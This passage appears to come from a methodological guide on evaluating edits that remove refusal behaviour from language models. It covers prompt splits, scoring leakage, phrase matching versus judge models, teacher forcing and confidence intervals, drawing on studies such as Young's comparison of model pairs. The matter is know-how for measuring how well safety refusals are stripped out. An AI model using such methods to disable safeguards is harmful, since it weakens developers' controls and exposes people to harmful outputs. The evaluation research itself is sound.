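Removing duplicates makes the prompts different from one another, but they can still share a source, topic, language and format. Each one the evaluator changes lets the test support a broader claim.

| What is new in the final test | What it may still share with the fitting and tuning prompts | What low residual refusal supports |
|---|---|---|
| Only the replies | The prompts themselves | The result is not a lucky draw of replies |
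| The prompts | Source, topics, phrasing | The edit works on similar prompts |
| The source | Topics, language, format | The edit does not depend on one dataset's phrasing |
| The topic | Language, format | The edit works on subjects absent from fitting and tuning |
| The language or format | Topics, unless these also change | The edit works when people ask in another way |

A model that samples its words at random can answer the same prompt differently each time. Chang and colleagues collected 20 replies to each prompt, used half of them to find the 322 prompts that most often broke a model, and measured the model on the other half. The chance failures that helped a prompt get selected therefore do not count in the measurement. This split would not show whether an edit had fitted the prompts themselves, because both halves are replies to the same prompts.

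Suppose a researcher fits an edit on 100 AdvBench prompts and tests it on 420. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so these sizes are consistent with two sets that don't overlap, but they don't prove it. If the researcher drew each set independently at random from the full list, about 81 of the 100 fitting prompts would also appear in the test set (100 × 420/520). A reader needs either a statement that the sets are disjoint or the lists of prompts.

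Even if they are disjoint, this is a same-source split, so it can't reveal whether the edit depends on AdvBench's usual phrasing.

**A new source.** Zhang and colleagues tested their edit on 450 prompts from the same source as its fitting prompts and on 273 from StrongREJECT. Their score was the share of outputs in which a judge found both the chain of thought and the answer safe. One might expect the edit to do better on the familiar source, but the opposite happened:

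| Test set | Relation to the direction's fitting prompts | Safe before the edit | Safe after the edit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 prompts in 45 harm categories | Same source | 47.5% | 75.0% | 27.5 points |
| 273 StrongREJECT prompts | New source | 29.1% | 82.1% | 53.0 points |

The lower starting point on StrongREJECT doesn't explain this, because the edit also made a larger share of the unsafe outputs safe there, about 75% compared with 52%. More likely, the two sets differ in difficulty, for instance because the 45 categories include requests that the edit handles badly. A gap between a familiar and a new source therefore combines the effects of familiarity and difficulty. To separate them, a researcher can keep the test set fixed and compare an edit fitted on data from the same source with one fitted on data from another. If both do equally well, familiarity with the source adds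 little.

StrongREJECT is also only partly independent. The benchmark has 313 prompts, and Zhang and colleagues left out 40 that they had used during development. For one experiment with a weaker version of the edit, they used 32 of those 40 to choose how long to optimise the direction, then tested the result on the remaining 273. The test prompts in that experiment therefore came from the same source as the tuning prompts, though not the fitting prompts.

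Prompts from a new source often cover familiar topics, so testing whether an edit works on new topics requires splitting the prompts by topic, for example by holding out whole categories. With 450 prompts in 45 categories, a researcher could fit and tune an edit on 36 categories, test it on the other 9, and do this five times so that each category is tested once. This produces five edits, so the average score measures how well the method generalizes to new topics, not how well any one edit works. The researcher must also repeat the tuning each time, or the held-out categories will influence the choice of settings.

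The topic of the prompts can reverse a comparison between models, and an evaluator who uses only one kind of prompt will miss the reversal. After direction-based edits, the newer of Young's two Gemma models kept more refusal than the older one on malicious-code requests but less on the public benchmarks.

Translating a prompt that was used to fit the edit, or wrapping it in a jailbreak template, leaves the request unchanged. To test a new language or format, the evaluator should therefore translate or wrap held-out prompts, and score each one in its original form as well. Any difference in refusal between the two versions then comes from the language or format, or from errors in translation or scoring. String checks can't find duplicates across languages, so the search has to compare translations or use an embedding model that covers both languages. Zhang and colleagues used only English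 prompts to train the classifier that triggers their edit, and they warn that another language or dialect could change how often it triggers.

### Harmless prompts

Harmless prompts need the same division, because selection bias affects them too. An edit chosen for barely changing the model's outputs on 100 harmless prompts will tend to change them more on other harmless prompts, so the final test of whether the edited model still answers ordinary requests needs new prompts.

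Datasets of harmless prompts can also share a source under different names. The harmless prompts used by Arditi and colleagues, Young's "harmless_alpaca" dataset and the 500 harmless test prompts in *REACT* all come from Alpaca, a set of instructions released by Stanford researchers in 2023. Young used Alpaca prompts for fitting and tuning but took the 350 harmless test prompts from JailbreakBench and XSTest. None of the 350 matched any of the 31,323 prompts in the Alpaca-based dataset. Young ran this check only after the evaluation, which is acceptable because the test list was already fixed and the check's result couldn't change it.

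Some collections pair each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. Both prompts in a pair should go in the same split, since otherwise the topic and much of the wording of a test prompt will already have influenced the edit.

Zhang and colleagues split their harmless prompts into 360 to fit the classifier that triggers their edit, 90 to help set its threshold and 500 for the final test. The test prompts are everyday instructions of 4 to 19 words, so the test gives little evidence of whether the edit harms longer or more technical work. Of the 500, 173 refer to missing text, such as a request to rewrite "the following sentence" with no sentence after it. If a model sensibly asks for the missing text, a judge could mistake its reply for a refusal. Every version of the model received the same incomplete prompts, so comparisons between versions remain fair, but the absolute refusal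 rates may be inaccurate.

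## Choosing a scoring rule that does not leak

A final test on entirely new prompts can still overstate an edit's success if it identifies refusals with the same rule as the search that chose the edit. The search may have chosen the edit because it produces replies that the rule misclassifies, and the rule will misclassify such replies on new prompts too. Some tests even give the model part of the correct answer.

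### When the search and the test count the same phrases

Many removal tools count refusals by checking replies for stock phrases, a method called phrase matching. The tool Young used checks the first 100 tokens (words or word pieces) of each reply for 33 phrases. Phrase matching is attractive because it is quick, and a search with 100 trials and 100 tuning prompts has 10,000 replies to score.

The count falls when an edited model refuses in unlisted words, but also when it changes the subject or produces broken text. Suppose a search compares two edits on 100 tuning prompts:

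| | Refusals with a listed phrase | Refusals in other words | All refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Edit B | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The search keeps edit B, which refuses twice as often as edit A. Edit B would again score about 10% on new prompts of the same kind. Unlike selection bias, this error persists on new prompts because it comes from the edit and the phrase list.

The share of refusals that a list misses varies. In *Look Before You Steer*, a study of edits that add refusal, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that their list caught 57.5% of refusals. *Refusal Steering* (2025) argues that phrase patterns don't work on the most advanced models, which may, for example, try to persuade the user of a different account of the subject. Young also cites an unreviewed report from a practitioner in which phrase matching found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 prompts and a judge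 model found more than 33.

Phrase matching can also overcount refusals. If a model answers in full but adds a warning that the request is unethical, the answer counts as a refusal whenever the warning contains a listed phrase.

### Phrase matching and a judge on the same replies

Young expected phrase matching to undercount refusals in edited models, and tested this by scoring the same replies with the phrase list and with WildGuard. The replies came from 42 edited models and were up to 512 tokens long. Contrary to the prediction, counting phrases in the first 100 tokens, as in the search, gave an average refusal rate slightly higher than WildGuard's, by only 0.5 percentage points. But the two rates for a single model differed by 7.0 points on average. The difference was statistically significant in 25 models, and the phrase-matching rate was higher in 14 of these and lower in 11.

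The averages nearly matched because two large errors cancelled out. Phrase matching gave a refusal rate 10.4 points below WildGuard's in replies that ended before the 512-token limit, and 11.0 points above it in replies cut off by the limit. Each group held about half the replies. The shorter replies probably include many refusals that use none of the listed phrases, and the longer ones many answers with a warning near the start. When Young searched the full replies for phrases, the rate rose to 39.9%, against WildGuard's 31.5%, mainly because of phrases that appeared after the first 100 tokens.

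Since average rates can match even when two measures disagree about individual replies, it's better to compare them reply by reply. The share of matching labels is easy to compute but includes matches that would happen by chance. Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for this. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a safety benchmark that uses κ to check its judges against people, gives the formula:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

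Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching labels, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each rater kept its own rate of refusal labels but assigned them independently of the other. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

For the 32 larger edited models in Young's study, phrase matching labelled 42.0% of full replies as refusals and WildGuard 32.3%. The two labels matched on 71.8% of replies. By chance, both would say "refusal" on 0.420 × 0.323 of the replies and "not a refusal" on 0.580 × 0.677, which adds up to 52.8%. So

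κ = (0.718 − 0.528) / (1 − 0.528) ≈ 0.40

On the unedited models, κ was 0.73:

| Models | Refusals by phrase list | Refusals by WildGuard | Matching labels | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 unedited models | 82.8% | 80.2% | 91.7% | 0.73 |
| 32 larger edited models | 42.0% | 32.3% | 71.8% | 0.40 |
| 10 smaller edited models | 33.3% | 29.1% | 71.1% | 0.33 |
| 8 edited models published by others | 22.9% | 6.4% | 78.6% | 0.18 |

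The last row shows why κ has to be read alongside the other columns. The labels in that row match more often than in the two rows above, but κ is lower because two raters will agree on most replies by chance when refusals are rare.

Young had no human labels for these replies, so the study cannot show which measure was right. A second judge model, Qwen3Guard, agreed with WildGuard much more closely (κ = 0.82), but two judge models can make the same mistakes. Phrase matching can also give the lower rate on full replies. *Genesis Steering* (2026) compared a phrase pattern with a judge model on 28,400 replies to harmless requests from models whose activations had been edited. The judge classified 46.3% of replies as refusals and the pattern classified 34.4%, with a κ of 0.70.

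### Checking judges against people

Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) collected a small set of human labels for *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, which tested ten models and an edited version of each. Two people labelled all 20 models' replies to the same 10 prompts and agreed on 195 of the 200 replies. Agnihotri and colleagues then correlated each automated judge's refusal counts per model with the human counts. The correlation was about 0.98 for ChatGPT-5, 0.79 for the open model GLM-4, 0.75 for a phrase list, and negative for GPT-oss, another open model.

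The phrase list tended to count disclaimers in otherwise harmless answers as refusals. Smaller judge models often missed refusals that were indirect or mixed with some help.

These results favour ChatGPT-5 over the other judges, but a correlation between counts is weaker evidence than agreement on individual replies. If a judge misses one refusal and wrongly labels another reply from the same model as a refusal, the count is still right. Ten prompts also cover few of the ways a model can refuse.

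In the same study, the models also judged their own replies, but unreliably. SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labelled nearly all replies to harmful prompts as refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5 labelled as answers. The mismatch with ChatGPT-5 was larger for edited models, so an edited model is a poor judge of its own refusals.

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a refusal benchmark, has a much larger set of human labels, more than 7,000. Young reports agreement with these labels of κ = 0.37 for phrase matching, 0.61 for WildGuard and about 0.81 for judge models trained on human labels. This ranking supports using a trained judge, but κ fell after editing in Young's study, so a judge's accuracy on ordinary replies may not carry over to edited models.

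### When the test supplies part of the answer

Research on editing facts has had a more direct form of leakage, in which a scoring procedure called teacher forcing shows the model the correct answer. A language model normally writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Under teacher forcing, the evaluator replaces the model's earlier tokens with those of the correct answer.

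In the Grete Stern example, the edited model should answer "Horacio Coppola", which we can treat as two tokens. If it begins with "John", it has failed, and if it were generating freely it would continue with some other surname. Under teacher forcing, the evaluator records one error, then feeds in "Horacio" and has the model predict the next token. The model may now produce "Coppola" simply because the two names often occur together, and it scores 50% for an answer it would not have given on its own.

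In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues measured how much such scoring matters. They built a benchmark, QAEdit, with 19,249 questions from three public question-answering datasets, and for each model used only the questions it got wrong before editing. They also used ZsRE and CounterFact. Each edit changed one fact and started from the original model. The usual scoring presented the question alone, used teacher forcing, cut the reply to the length of the correct answer, and gave credit for each matching token. The realistic scoring put instructions or other context before the question, let the model write and stop by itself, and used a judge model to decide whether the answer was correct.

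| Benchmark | Success under usual scoring | Success under realistic scoring |
|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 95.6% | 43.8% |
| CounterFact | 96.5% | 55.7% |
| QAEdit | 95.6% | 38.9% |

These figures are averages over six editing methods and three models, tested on the same questions used to make the edits. Success also fell sharply on the two older benchmarks, so harder questions in QAEdit cannot be the main explanation.

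Yang and colleagues then varied the parts of the scoring separately on 3,000 QAEdit questions with one model, Llama-3-8B. The table below arranges their results so that each row keeps the changes above it and adds one more. The columns are three editing methods.

| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100.0% | 98.5% | 90.8% |
| Add instructions before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 83.8% |
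| Stop teacher forcing | 80.0% | 85.1% | 59.2% |
| Replace token matching with a judge model | 75.1% | 78.3% | 48.2% |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 10.8% |

Teacher forcing accounts for 8 to 25 points here, but letting the model decide when to stop lowers scores more, by 22 to 37 points. Cutting the reply at the length of the correct answer also uses information that a real user would not have, and it hides any errors that follow. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, for example, one edited model gave the target answer, "April 1st", and continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". The size of each drop depends on the order of the changes. Without instructions before the question, stopping teacher forcing lowers ROME's score by only 1.8 points.

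Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, argue that the realistic scoring introduces a bias of its own by having a judge assess replies of up to 512 tokens when most target answers have fewer than five. A model that gives the right name and then repeats it has arguably learned the fact but not when to stop. The final drop in the table therefore combines failures to learn the fact with failures to stop.

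Their own results still confirm that teacher forcing raises scores. An unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 45.7% on the target answers with teacher forcing and 18.1% when it had to write the exact answer itself. Much of a teacher-forced score can therefore be unrelated to the edit.

Gu and colleagues also gave edited models a multiple-choice question that listed the old and new answers and, in one version, the option "uncertain". They call it "surface compliance" when a model writes the new answer to an open-ended question but doesn't choose it from the list.

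| Model | New answer, teacher forcing | New answer, written exactly | New answer, chosen from a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7% | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 37.3% |

AlphaEdit still performs well, but models edited with the other two methods choose the new answer barely more often than the unedited model does. Gu and colleagues conclude that these edits changed the output without replacing the stored fact. A more cautious reading is that the edits do not carry over to a different format, since showing the old answer may itself cause the model to recall it. On either reading, success in one format was poor evidence of success in the other.

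The same scoring problem affects tests of locality, which check that an edit has left other facts unchanged. These tests often compare the edited model's answers with reference answers from a dataset. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, put 2,000 such questions to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Only about 33% of its answers agreed with the reference, so on most questions there was no correct knowledge for an edit to damage. Yet the teacher-forced score was almost the same on the questions the model answered correctly (40.6%) as on the others (37.6%), partly because a model shown "Massachusetts" can often continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

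Liu and colleagues propose dropping the reference answers and comparing the model's next-token probabilities at the end of each question before and after the edit. Someone evaluating refusal removal can do the same with harmless prompts, comparing the edited model with the original rather than with a dataset's reference answers.

### Judges, human labels and separate outcomes

A phrase list can still be useful during a search because it takes little compute, but the final score should come from a judge that the search did not use and that is independent of the tested model. WildGuard and the OLMo models in Young's study come from the same developer, and the OLMo training data include about 50,000 prompts from the dataset used to train WildGuard. Young therefore checked the results with Qwen3Guard. Scored by WildGuard, the newer OLMo model kept 36.9 points more refusal than the older one after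 direction-based edits. The difference was 32.3 points with Qwen3Guard, so the finding that the newer model kept more refusal did not depend on the shared data.

Even an independent judge makes mistakes, and a sample of edited replies labelled by people shows how many. Suppose the judge catches a share *s* of true refusals and wrongly flags a share *f* of other replies. If it reports a refusal rate *q*, the true rate is approximately

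(*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If the reported rate is 10%, *s* is 57.5% (the value for Khan and colleagues' phrase list) and *f* is assumed to be 1%, the estimate is (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.575 − 0.01), or about 16%. Both *s* and *f* must be measured on the edited model's replies, because an edit can change how a model words its refusals. The labellers should not know which model wrote a reply, and at least two of them should label each reply independently before they settle their differences.

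Young suggests labelling 100 replies on which the measures disagree and 50 on which they agree for each pair of models. If a measure is wrong in about 10% of the disagreements, labelling 100 of them gives that rate to within about 6 percentage points. The 50 agreements can reveal errors that both measures share. Because disagreements make up a far larger share of this sample than of the full test, the evaluator has to weight the two groups by their shares of the full test before calculating *s* and *f*. If the evaluator also uses the human labels to choose the best of several judges, they need to check that judge's accuracy on further replies, because the labels used to choose it overstate its accuracy, just as a tuning score overstates an edit.

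Labelling replies only as "refusal" or "not a refusal" leaves the evaluator to decide where everything else belongs. Xie and colleagues count a reply as fulfilment if it contains substantial help, even after a disclaimer, and count all other replies as refusals. Broken text is then a refusal, whereas phrase matching would usually count it as a success for the edit. Suppose 300 replies from an edited model divide as follows:

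| Outcome | Replies |
|---|---|
| Refusal | 30 |
| Useful compliance | 210 |
| Neither refusal nor useful help | 36 |
| Unusable text | 24 |

Counting only explicit refusals gives a residual refusal of 10%. The rule of Xie and colleagues gives 90/300, or 30%, for the same replies.

The extra categories can hold a substantial share of replies. When a separate classifier checked the replies from Young's larger edited models that WildGuard had not labelled as refusals, it judged only 75.1% to be harmful compliance. Broken text was rare there, at most 0.6% of any model's replies, but Khan and colleagues discarded about 24% of their data as broken in one setting. Their filter flagged replies with fewer than five tokens, replies that repeated one token more than 15 times in a row, and text to which the unedited model assigned extremely low probability.

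Compliance is harder to judge than refusal. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two judge models agreed almost perfectly on refusals by two chat models (κ = 0.96 and 0.95) but much less on unsafe compliance (0.47 and 0.21). In a pilot for that study, changing the judge raised the measured rate of unsafe compliance from 6.4% to 17.4%. It changed the measured effect of altering one part of the prompt much less, from 11.5 to 9.9 points, so comparisons made with one judge may be more reliable than absolute rates.

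Partial refusals need a stated rule as well. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) counts each one as half a refusal. In its human check, both disagreements with the judge were about whether a refusal was partial or full. If the evaluator publishes the count for every category, readers can see how much the residual refusal depends on that weighting.

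## Running the final test: sample size, repeat runs and a worked study

Once the evaluator has finalised the edit, the test prompts and the judge, the final test produces a count of refusals. Another sample of prompts would give a slightly different count, and a formula can estimate that variation. Making the edit again by the same method can change the count much more, and only repeat runs can measure how much.

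### How precise a refusal count is

Suppose an evaluator gives the same 39 prompts to two edited versions of one model. Edit A still refuses 7 of them (17.9%) and edit B refuses none. A sample of 39 prompts is too small to conclude that edit B never refuses, so the evaluator needs a range of plausible refusal rates.

The Wilson interval provides one. A possible true rate *p* belongs in the 95% interval if the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard deviations of it, where the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for *n* prompts. Solving for *p* gives the two ends of the interval:

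[ *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p̂* is the observed rate and *z* is 1.96. The interval is 9.0% to 32.7% for edit A and 0% to 9.0% for edit B. If edit B's true rate were 9%, 39 prompts would produce 3.5 refusals on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8, so a count of zero would be just within 1.96 standard deviations of the average. The simpler formula in many textbooks, *p̂* ± 1.96 √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), gives edit B an interval from 0% to 0%, which is clearly wrong.

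More prompts narrow the interval, but slowly:

| Final test prompts | 95% interval if the model refuses 10% | 95% interval if it refuses none |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.0% to 23.1% | 0% to 8.8% |
| 100 | 5.5% to 17.4% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 400 | 7.4% to 13.3% | 0% to 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.3% to 12.0% | 0% to 0.4% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many prompts. An evaluator who sees no refusals needs at least 381 prompts to support a claim that the refusal rate is below 1%. These numbers apply to each group that the evaluator reports separately. If a test set of 1,000 prompts contains only 40 about one topic, the result for that topic is as imprecise as the result in the first row.

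The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. The 1,212 jailbreak prompts used by Chang and colleagues contain only 300 different requests, and a model that refuses a request in one template is more likely to refuse it in another. An interval calculated from 1,212 prompts would therefore be too narrow.

### Comparing two edits on the same prompts

Since edits A and B received the same prompts, the evaluator can compare them prompt by prompt. McNemar's test ignores the prompts on which they agree, because these don't favour either edit. If the edits were equally likely to refuse, then on each remaining prompt A would be as likely as B to be the one that refused.

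Edit B refused nothing, so there are 7 disagreements, and A refused in all of them. The chance that seven fair coin tosses all land on the same given side is (1/2)⁷. The exact test doubles this to allow for an equally extreme result in the other direction:

2 × (1/2)⁷ = 0.016

A difference this lopsided would be fairly unlikely if the edits were equally good. With five disagreements, the p-value is 0.063 even if all five favour the same edit, so a test can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold with fewer than six.

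Neither calculation can show whether the 39 prompts were held out. Suppose a search selected edit B as the best of many candidates, while edit A came from a fixed rule. If some of the 39 prompts were also used for tuning in that search, selection bias favours edit B and may partly explain the small *p*-value. The evaluator has to check the 39 prompts against the fitting and tuning prompts of both edits before interpreting the result.

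On larger test sets, the paired test can detect a difference between two models even when their separate intervals overlap. In Young's study, after the same direction-based edit, an older Mistral model still refused 32.8% of prompts (interval 29.9% to 35.8%) and a newer one refused 28.5% (25.7% to 31.4%). The older model alone refused 141 prompts and the newer one alone refused 99, a difference that was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048).

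That *p*-value is corrected for the number of comparisons. Young's main analysis had 23 tests, and at a threshold of 0.05 about one of them would be significant by chance even if there were no real differences. Holm's method multiplies the smallest *p*-value by 23, the next by 22 and so on, and raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match. An evaluator who compares many edits and reports only the significant differences without such a correction repeats the error of picking the best of many candidates.

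### A worked study: five pairs of models

Young tested whether refusal is harder to remove from newer models, as the developer of one removal method had reported. The study paired an older and a newer model from each of four families (Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral), all with 22 to 32 billion parameters, and added a smaller pair, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B.

Young edited each model in four ways. Three were direction-based edits, which removed one or a few refusal directions. The fourth was an optimisation-based edit, which adjusted the weights so that the model processed harmful prompts more like harmless ones. The small pair also received a fifth edit, again direction-based, for a total of 42 edited models.

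The study used the prompts and search described earlier, with 400 fitting and 100 tuning prompts for each of the harmful and harmless sets, and 100 candidates per search. Only the extra edit on the small pair used no fitting prompts. Each chosen model then gave one reply to each of the 972 harmful and 350 harmless final test prompts.

The unedited models answered the same final test prompts, providing a baseline for measuring how much refusal each edit removed. For example, the newer Gemma model's refusal rate was 89.3% before one direction-based edit and 90.1% after it, so the edit had removed no refusal.

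The separate final test improves on an earlier comparison of removal tools. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) measured refusal on 100 prompts from the same dataset that supplied the later study's fitting and tuning prompts, and counted refusals with a phrase list. One of the four tools runs its own search to reduce refusals, so a reader would have to know which prompts that search used before treating the tool's refusal rate as held out.

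The later study also has weaknesses. Young did not preregister the hypotheses, wrote them after pilot runs on the small pair, and added several analyses after seeing the final results. The model always chose its most probable next token and answered without reasoning first, so the refusal rates may not hold in ordinary use, where models often sample tokens or reason before answering.

### What the final test found

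Residual refusal in the 42 edited models ranged from 0.6% to 90.1%. The table shows how much more the newer model of each pair refused than the older one, in percentage points:

| Pair | Unedited models | After direction-based edits (average) | After the optimisation-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
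| Small Qwen pair | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The results do not support a general claim that newer models resist removal. The clearest evidence for it comes from the OLMo pair, where the unedited models refused about equally often but the newer one kept far more refusal after direction-based edits. In the small pair, the newer model kept 17.3 points more refusal after these edits, but it had refused 16.4 points more before them. In the Mistral pair, the newer model refused much more often than the older one before the edits and about as often after them.

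The table also shows why a large number of prompts can give false confidence. Averaged over the four larger pairs, the increase after direction-based edits was 12.8 points. Young found an increase of this kind highly significant (*p* < 0.001) when treating the prompts as the unit of evidence, but the interval ran from −13.9 to +39.5 points when each pair counted as one observation. The second analysis is the right one for a claim about newer models in general, because thousands of replies from eight models still provide only four comparisons between an older and a newer model.

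The Gemma result depended on the source of the prompts. After direction-based edits, the newer model kept 49.3 points more refusal than the older one on the 200 malicious-code requests, but 6.8 points less on the 772 prompts from public benchmarks. The overall figure is the weighted average:

(200 × 49.3 − 772 × 6.8) / 972 ≈ +4.7 points

Malicious-code requests made up 21% of the test set. If they had made up less than about 12%, the same replies would have shown the newer model keeping less refusal overall than the older one. No mixture is obviously correct, so the evaluator should report each source separately and say how the total weights them.

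Other methods can also reach low refusal where one particular search struggles to. Young tested eight edited models published by other people, and four refused less than the best model from the study's own searches. For the newer of the larger Qwen models, a published version refused 1.4% of the final test prompts, compared with 14.0% for Young's best. Young's figures therefore show how much refusal remained after a limited search, but they don't establish the lowest rate an edit could reach.

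### Repeat runs

Each search starts from a random seed, a number that determines its random choices. To measure the seed's effect, Young repeated all ten searches on the small pair with a second seed and tested the resulting models on the same 972 prompts. Residual refusal changed significantly in every case, by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2.

The standard deviation of a single run follows from these differences. If *d* is the difference between the two runs of one edit, and there are *k* edits, then

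*σ* = √( Σ*d*² / 2*k* )

The 2 is there because a difference between two runs contains the random variation of both. Young obtained a standard deviation of 9.2 points, with an interval of 6.4 to 16.1. In three of the ten cases, the second run also processed fewer prompts at a time because the computer had run out of memory. Without those three cases, the standard deviation was 7.2 points.

Variation between runs can create an apparent difference between models. In the small pair, the newer model kept 14.2 points more refusal than the older one after the optimisation-based edit, but with the second seed the difference was 0.0.

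Young ran each edit of the larger models only once, so the study applied the small pair's standard deviation of 9.2 points to them. The difference between two separately edited models then has a standard deviation of 9.2 × √2, or about 13 points. Only 5 of the 16 differences between older and newer models were more than twice that. If variation is instead larger for refusal rates near 50% and smaller near 0% and 100%, only one difference was more than twice its standard deviation. Ten pairs of runs were too few to show which assumption fits better, and nobody has checked whether models several times larger vary by the same amount.

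Adding test prompts does little about this. For an edit that leaves about 20% refusal, the sampling of prompts contributes a standard deviation of 4.0 points with 100 prompts and 1.3 points with 972. Combining each with run-to-run variation of 9.2 points gives:

| Runs of the edit | Final test prompts | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | √(4.0² + 9.2²) ≈ 10.0 points |
| 1 | 972 | √(1.3² + 9.2²) ≈ 9.3 points |
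| 2 | 100 | √(4.0² + 9.2²/2) ≈ 7.6 points |
| 2 | 972 | √(1.3² + 9.2²/2) ≈ 6.6 points |

Two runs tested on 100 prompts measure the method more precisely than one run tested on 972, but the smaller test set is more likely to miss whole kinds of requests.

Whether run-to-run variation matters depends on the claim. If someone publishes an edited model and states its refusal rate, the weights are fixed and the Wilson interval is the relevant one. If the claim is that a method removes refusal, or that a particular model resists removal, the evaluator needs several runs. The report should include every run, because reporting only the best would bring back selection bias.

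Even rebuilding one chosen edit can change the result. Young's search measured temporary versions of each model, and a later step created the finished files. Young then rescored the finished versions of the 42 edited models and four extra control models on the tuning prompts. The refusal count rose in 27 of the 46, fell in 10 and stayed the same in 9. Such rises are expected, because remeasuring the lowest of many noisy scores usually gives a higher one. Most changes were small, but four optimisation-based edits that Young rebuilt on different hardware changed by 5 to 9 refusals out of 100. The final test should therefore use the finished file.

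### Comparing tuning scores with final scores

Young also compared the 42 models' refusal counts on the tuning prompts with their refusal rates on the final test. The rank correlation was 0.77, where 1 means both scores rank the models identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The tuning score was a useful guide to which models had lost most of their refusal, but it was less useful for close decisions. Among edits made to the same model with the same seed, the edit with the best tuning score also had the best final score in only 7 of 12 comparisons.

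Sometimes the two scores put a pair of models in opposite orders. One direction-based edit had these results on the small pair:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, tuning prompts | 99 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Edited model, tuning prompts | 55 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Unedited model, final test | 72.1% | 88.5% |
| Edited model, final test | 20.6% | 54.6% |

By the tuning score, the edit worked better on Qwen3.5-4B. By the final score, it worked much better on Qwen2.5-7B.

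Using the tuning prompts in the search can't explain the whole pattern. The resulting selection bias makes a tuning score too low, so refusal should rise on new prompts. It rose for Qwen3.5-4B, from 30% to 54.6%, but fell for Qwen2.5-7B, from 55% to 20.6%.

Several other things changed between the two tests. The tuning prompts were blunt harmful requests from one dataset, and both unedited models refused almost all of them. The final test included requests that the unedited Qwen2.5-7B often answered, so the edit had less refusal to remove. Dividing each edited model's refusal rate by its unedited rate roughly corrects for this. By that measure, Qwen2.5-7B kept 56% of its refusal on the tuning prompts and 29% on the final test, while Qwen3.5-4B kept 30% and 62%. The models' order still reverses between the tests, so different starting rates don't fully explain it.

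The scoring rule also changed, from a phrase list to WildGuard, and this alone can produce a large gap. The optimisation-based edit of the newer Gemma model scored 28 refusals out of 100 on the tuning prompts. On the final test, the phrase list still flagged 22.3% of replies as refusals, but WildGuard flagged only 0.6%, so most of the drop from 28% to 0.6% came from the change in scoring rule.

Finally, the tuning score varied between runs. When Young repeated the search on Qwen2.5-7B, the chosen edit had 20 refusals on the tuning prompts instead of 55. But the reversal in the table is not just due to one unusual run, because with the first seed, all five kinds of edit had a lower tuning score and a higher final score on the newer small model than on the older one.

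### Isolating the effect of leakage

To measure how much reusing prompts lowers a refusal score, an evaluator has to keep everything else the same. Young's study was not designed for this, but a random split of one source would do it:

1. Take harmful prompts from one source and remove duplicates and near-duplicates.
2. Divide them at random into two halves.
3. Use one half to tune the edit, and keep the other half away from every stage of making it.
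4. Fix the edit and have the model answer both halves under the same conditions.
5. Mix the replies together and score them all with one judge, which must not know which half a reply came from.

The difference between the halves estimates the bias:

bias ≈ (refusal on the unused half) − (refusal on the used half)

Because the split is random, neither half should be harder except by chance. Both halves use the same model and judge, so these cannot create a difference between the halves on average. The evaluator should also run the unedited model on both halves. If its refusal rate is 3 points higher on the unused half, that half probably contains more requests that are easy to refuse, which may explain some of the measured gap.

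To separate the two biases, the evaluator can randomly split the source into three parts, one for fitting, one for tuning and one left unused. The gap in results between the unused and fitting parts estimates fitting bias, and the gap between the unused and tuning parts estimates selection bias.

One split will usually be too imprecise. Suppose each half has 100 prompts, and that the true refusal rate is 20% but the tuning score is 15%, as in the earlier example with correlated errors. The standard error of the gap is about

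√(0.15 × 0.85/100 + 0.20 × 0.80/100) ≈ 5.4 points

which is larger than the bias of 5 points. Making both halves bigger doesn't solve the problem, because selection bias itself shrinks as the number of tuning prompts grows. The evaluator would end up measuring a smaller bias than the one in the original search.

A better solution is to keep the halves at their original size and repeat the whole procedure with new random splits. Ten repetitions would require ten searches instead of one, but would reduce the standard error to about 1.7 points if their errors were independent. Most prompts would also land in the used half in some repetitions and the unused half in others. Comparing a prompt's refusals between the two removes much of the effect of its difficulty.

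If the gap is near zero, reuse did little to distort that particular search. This is not evidence about requests from other sources, because both halves come from the same source.

### Side effects on unseen harmless prompts

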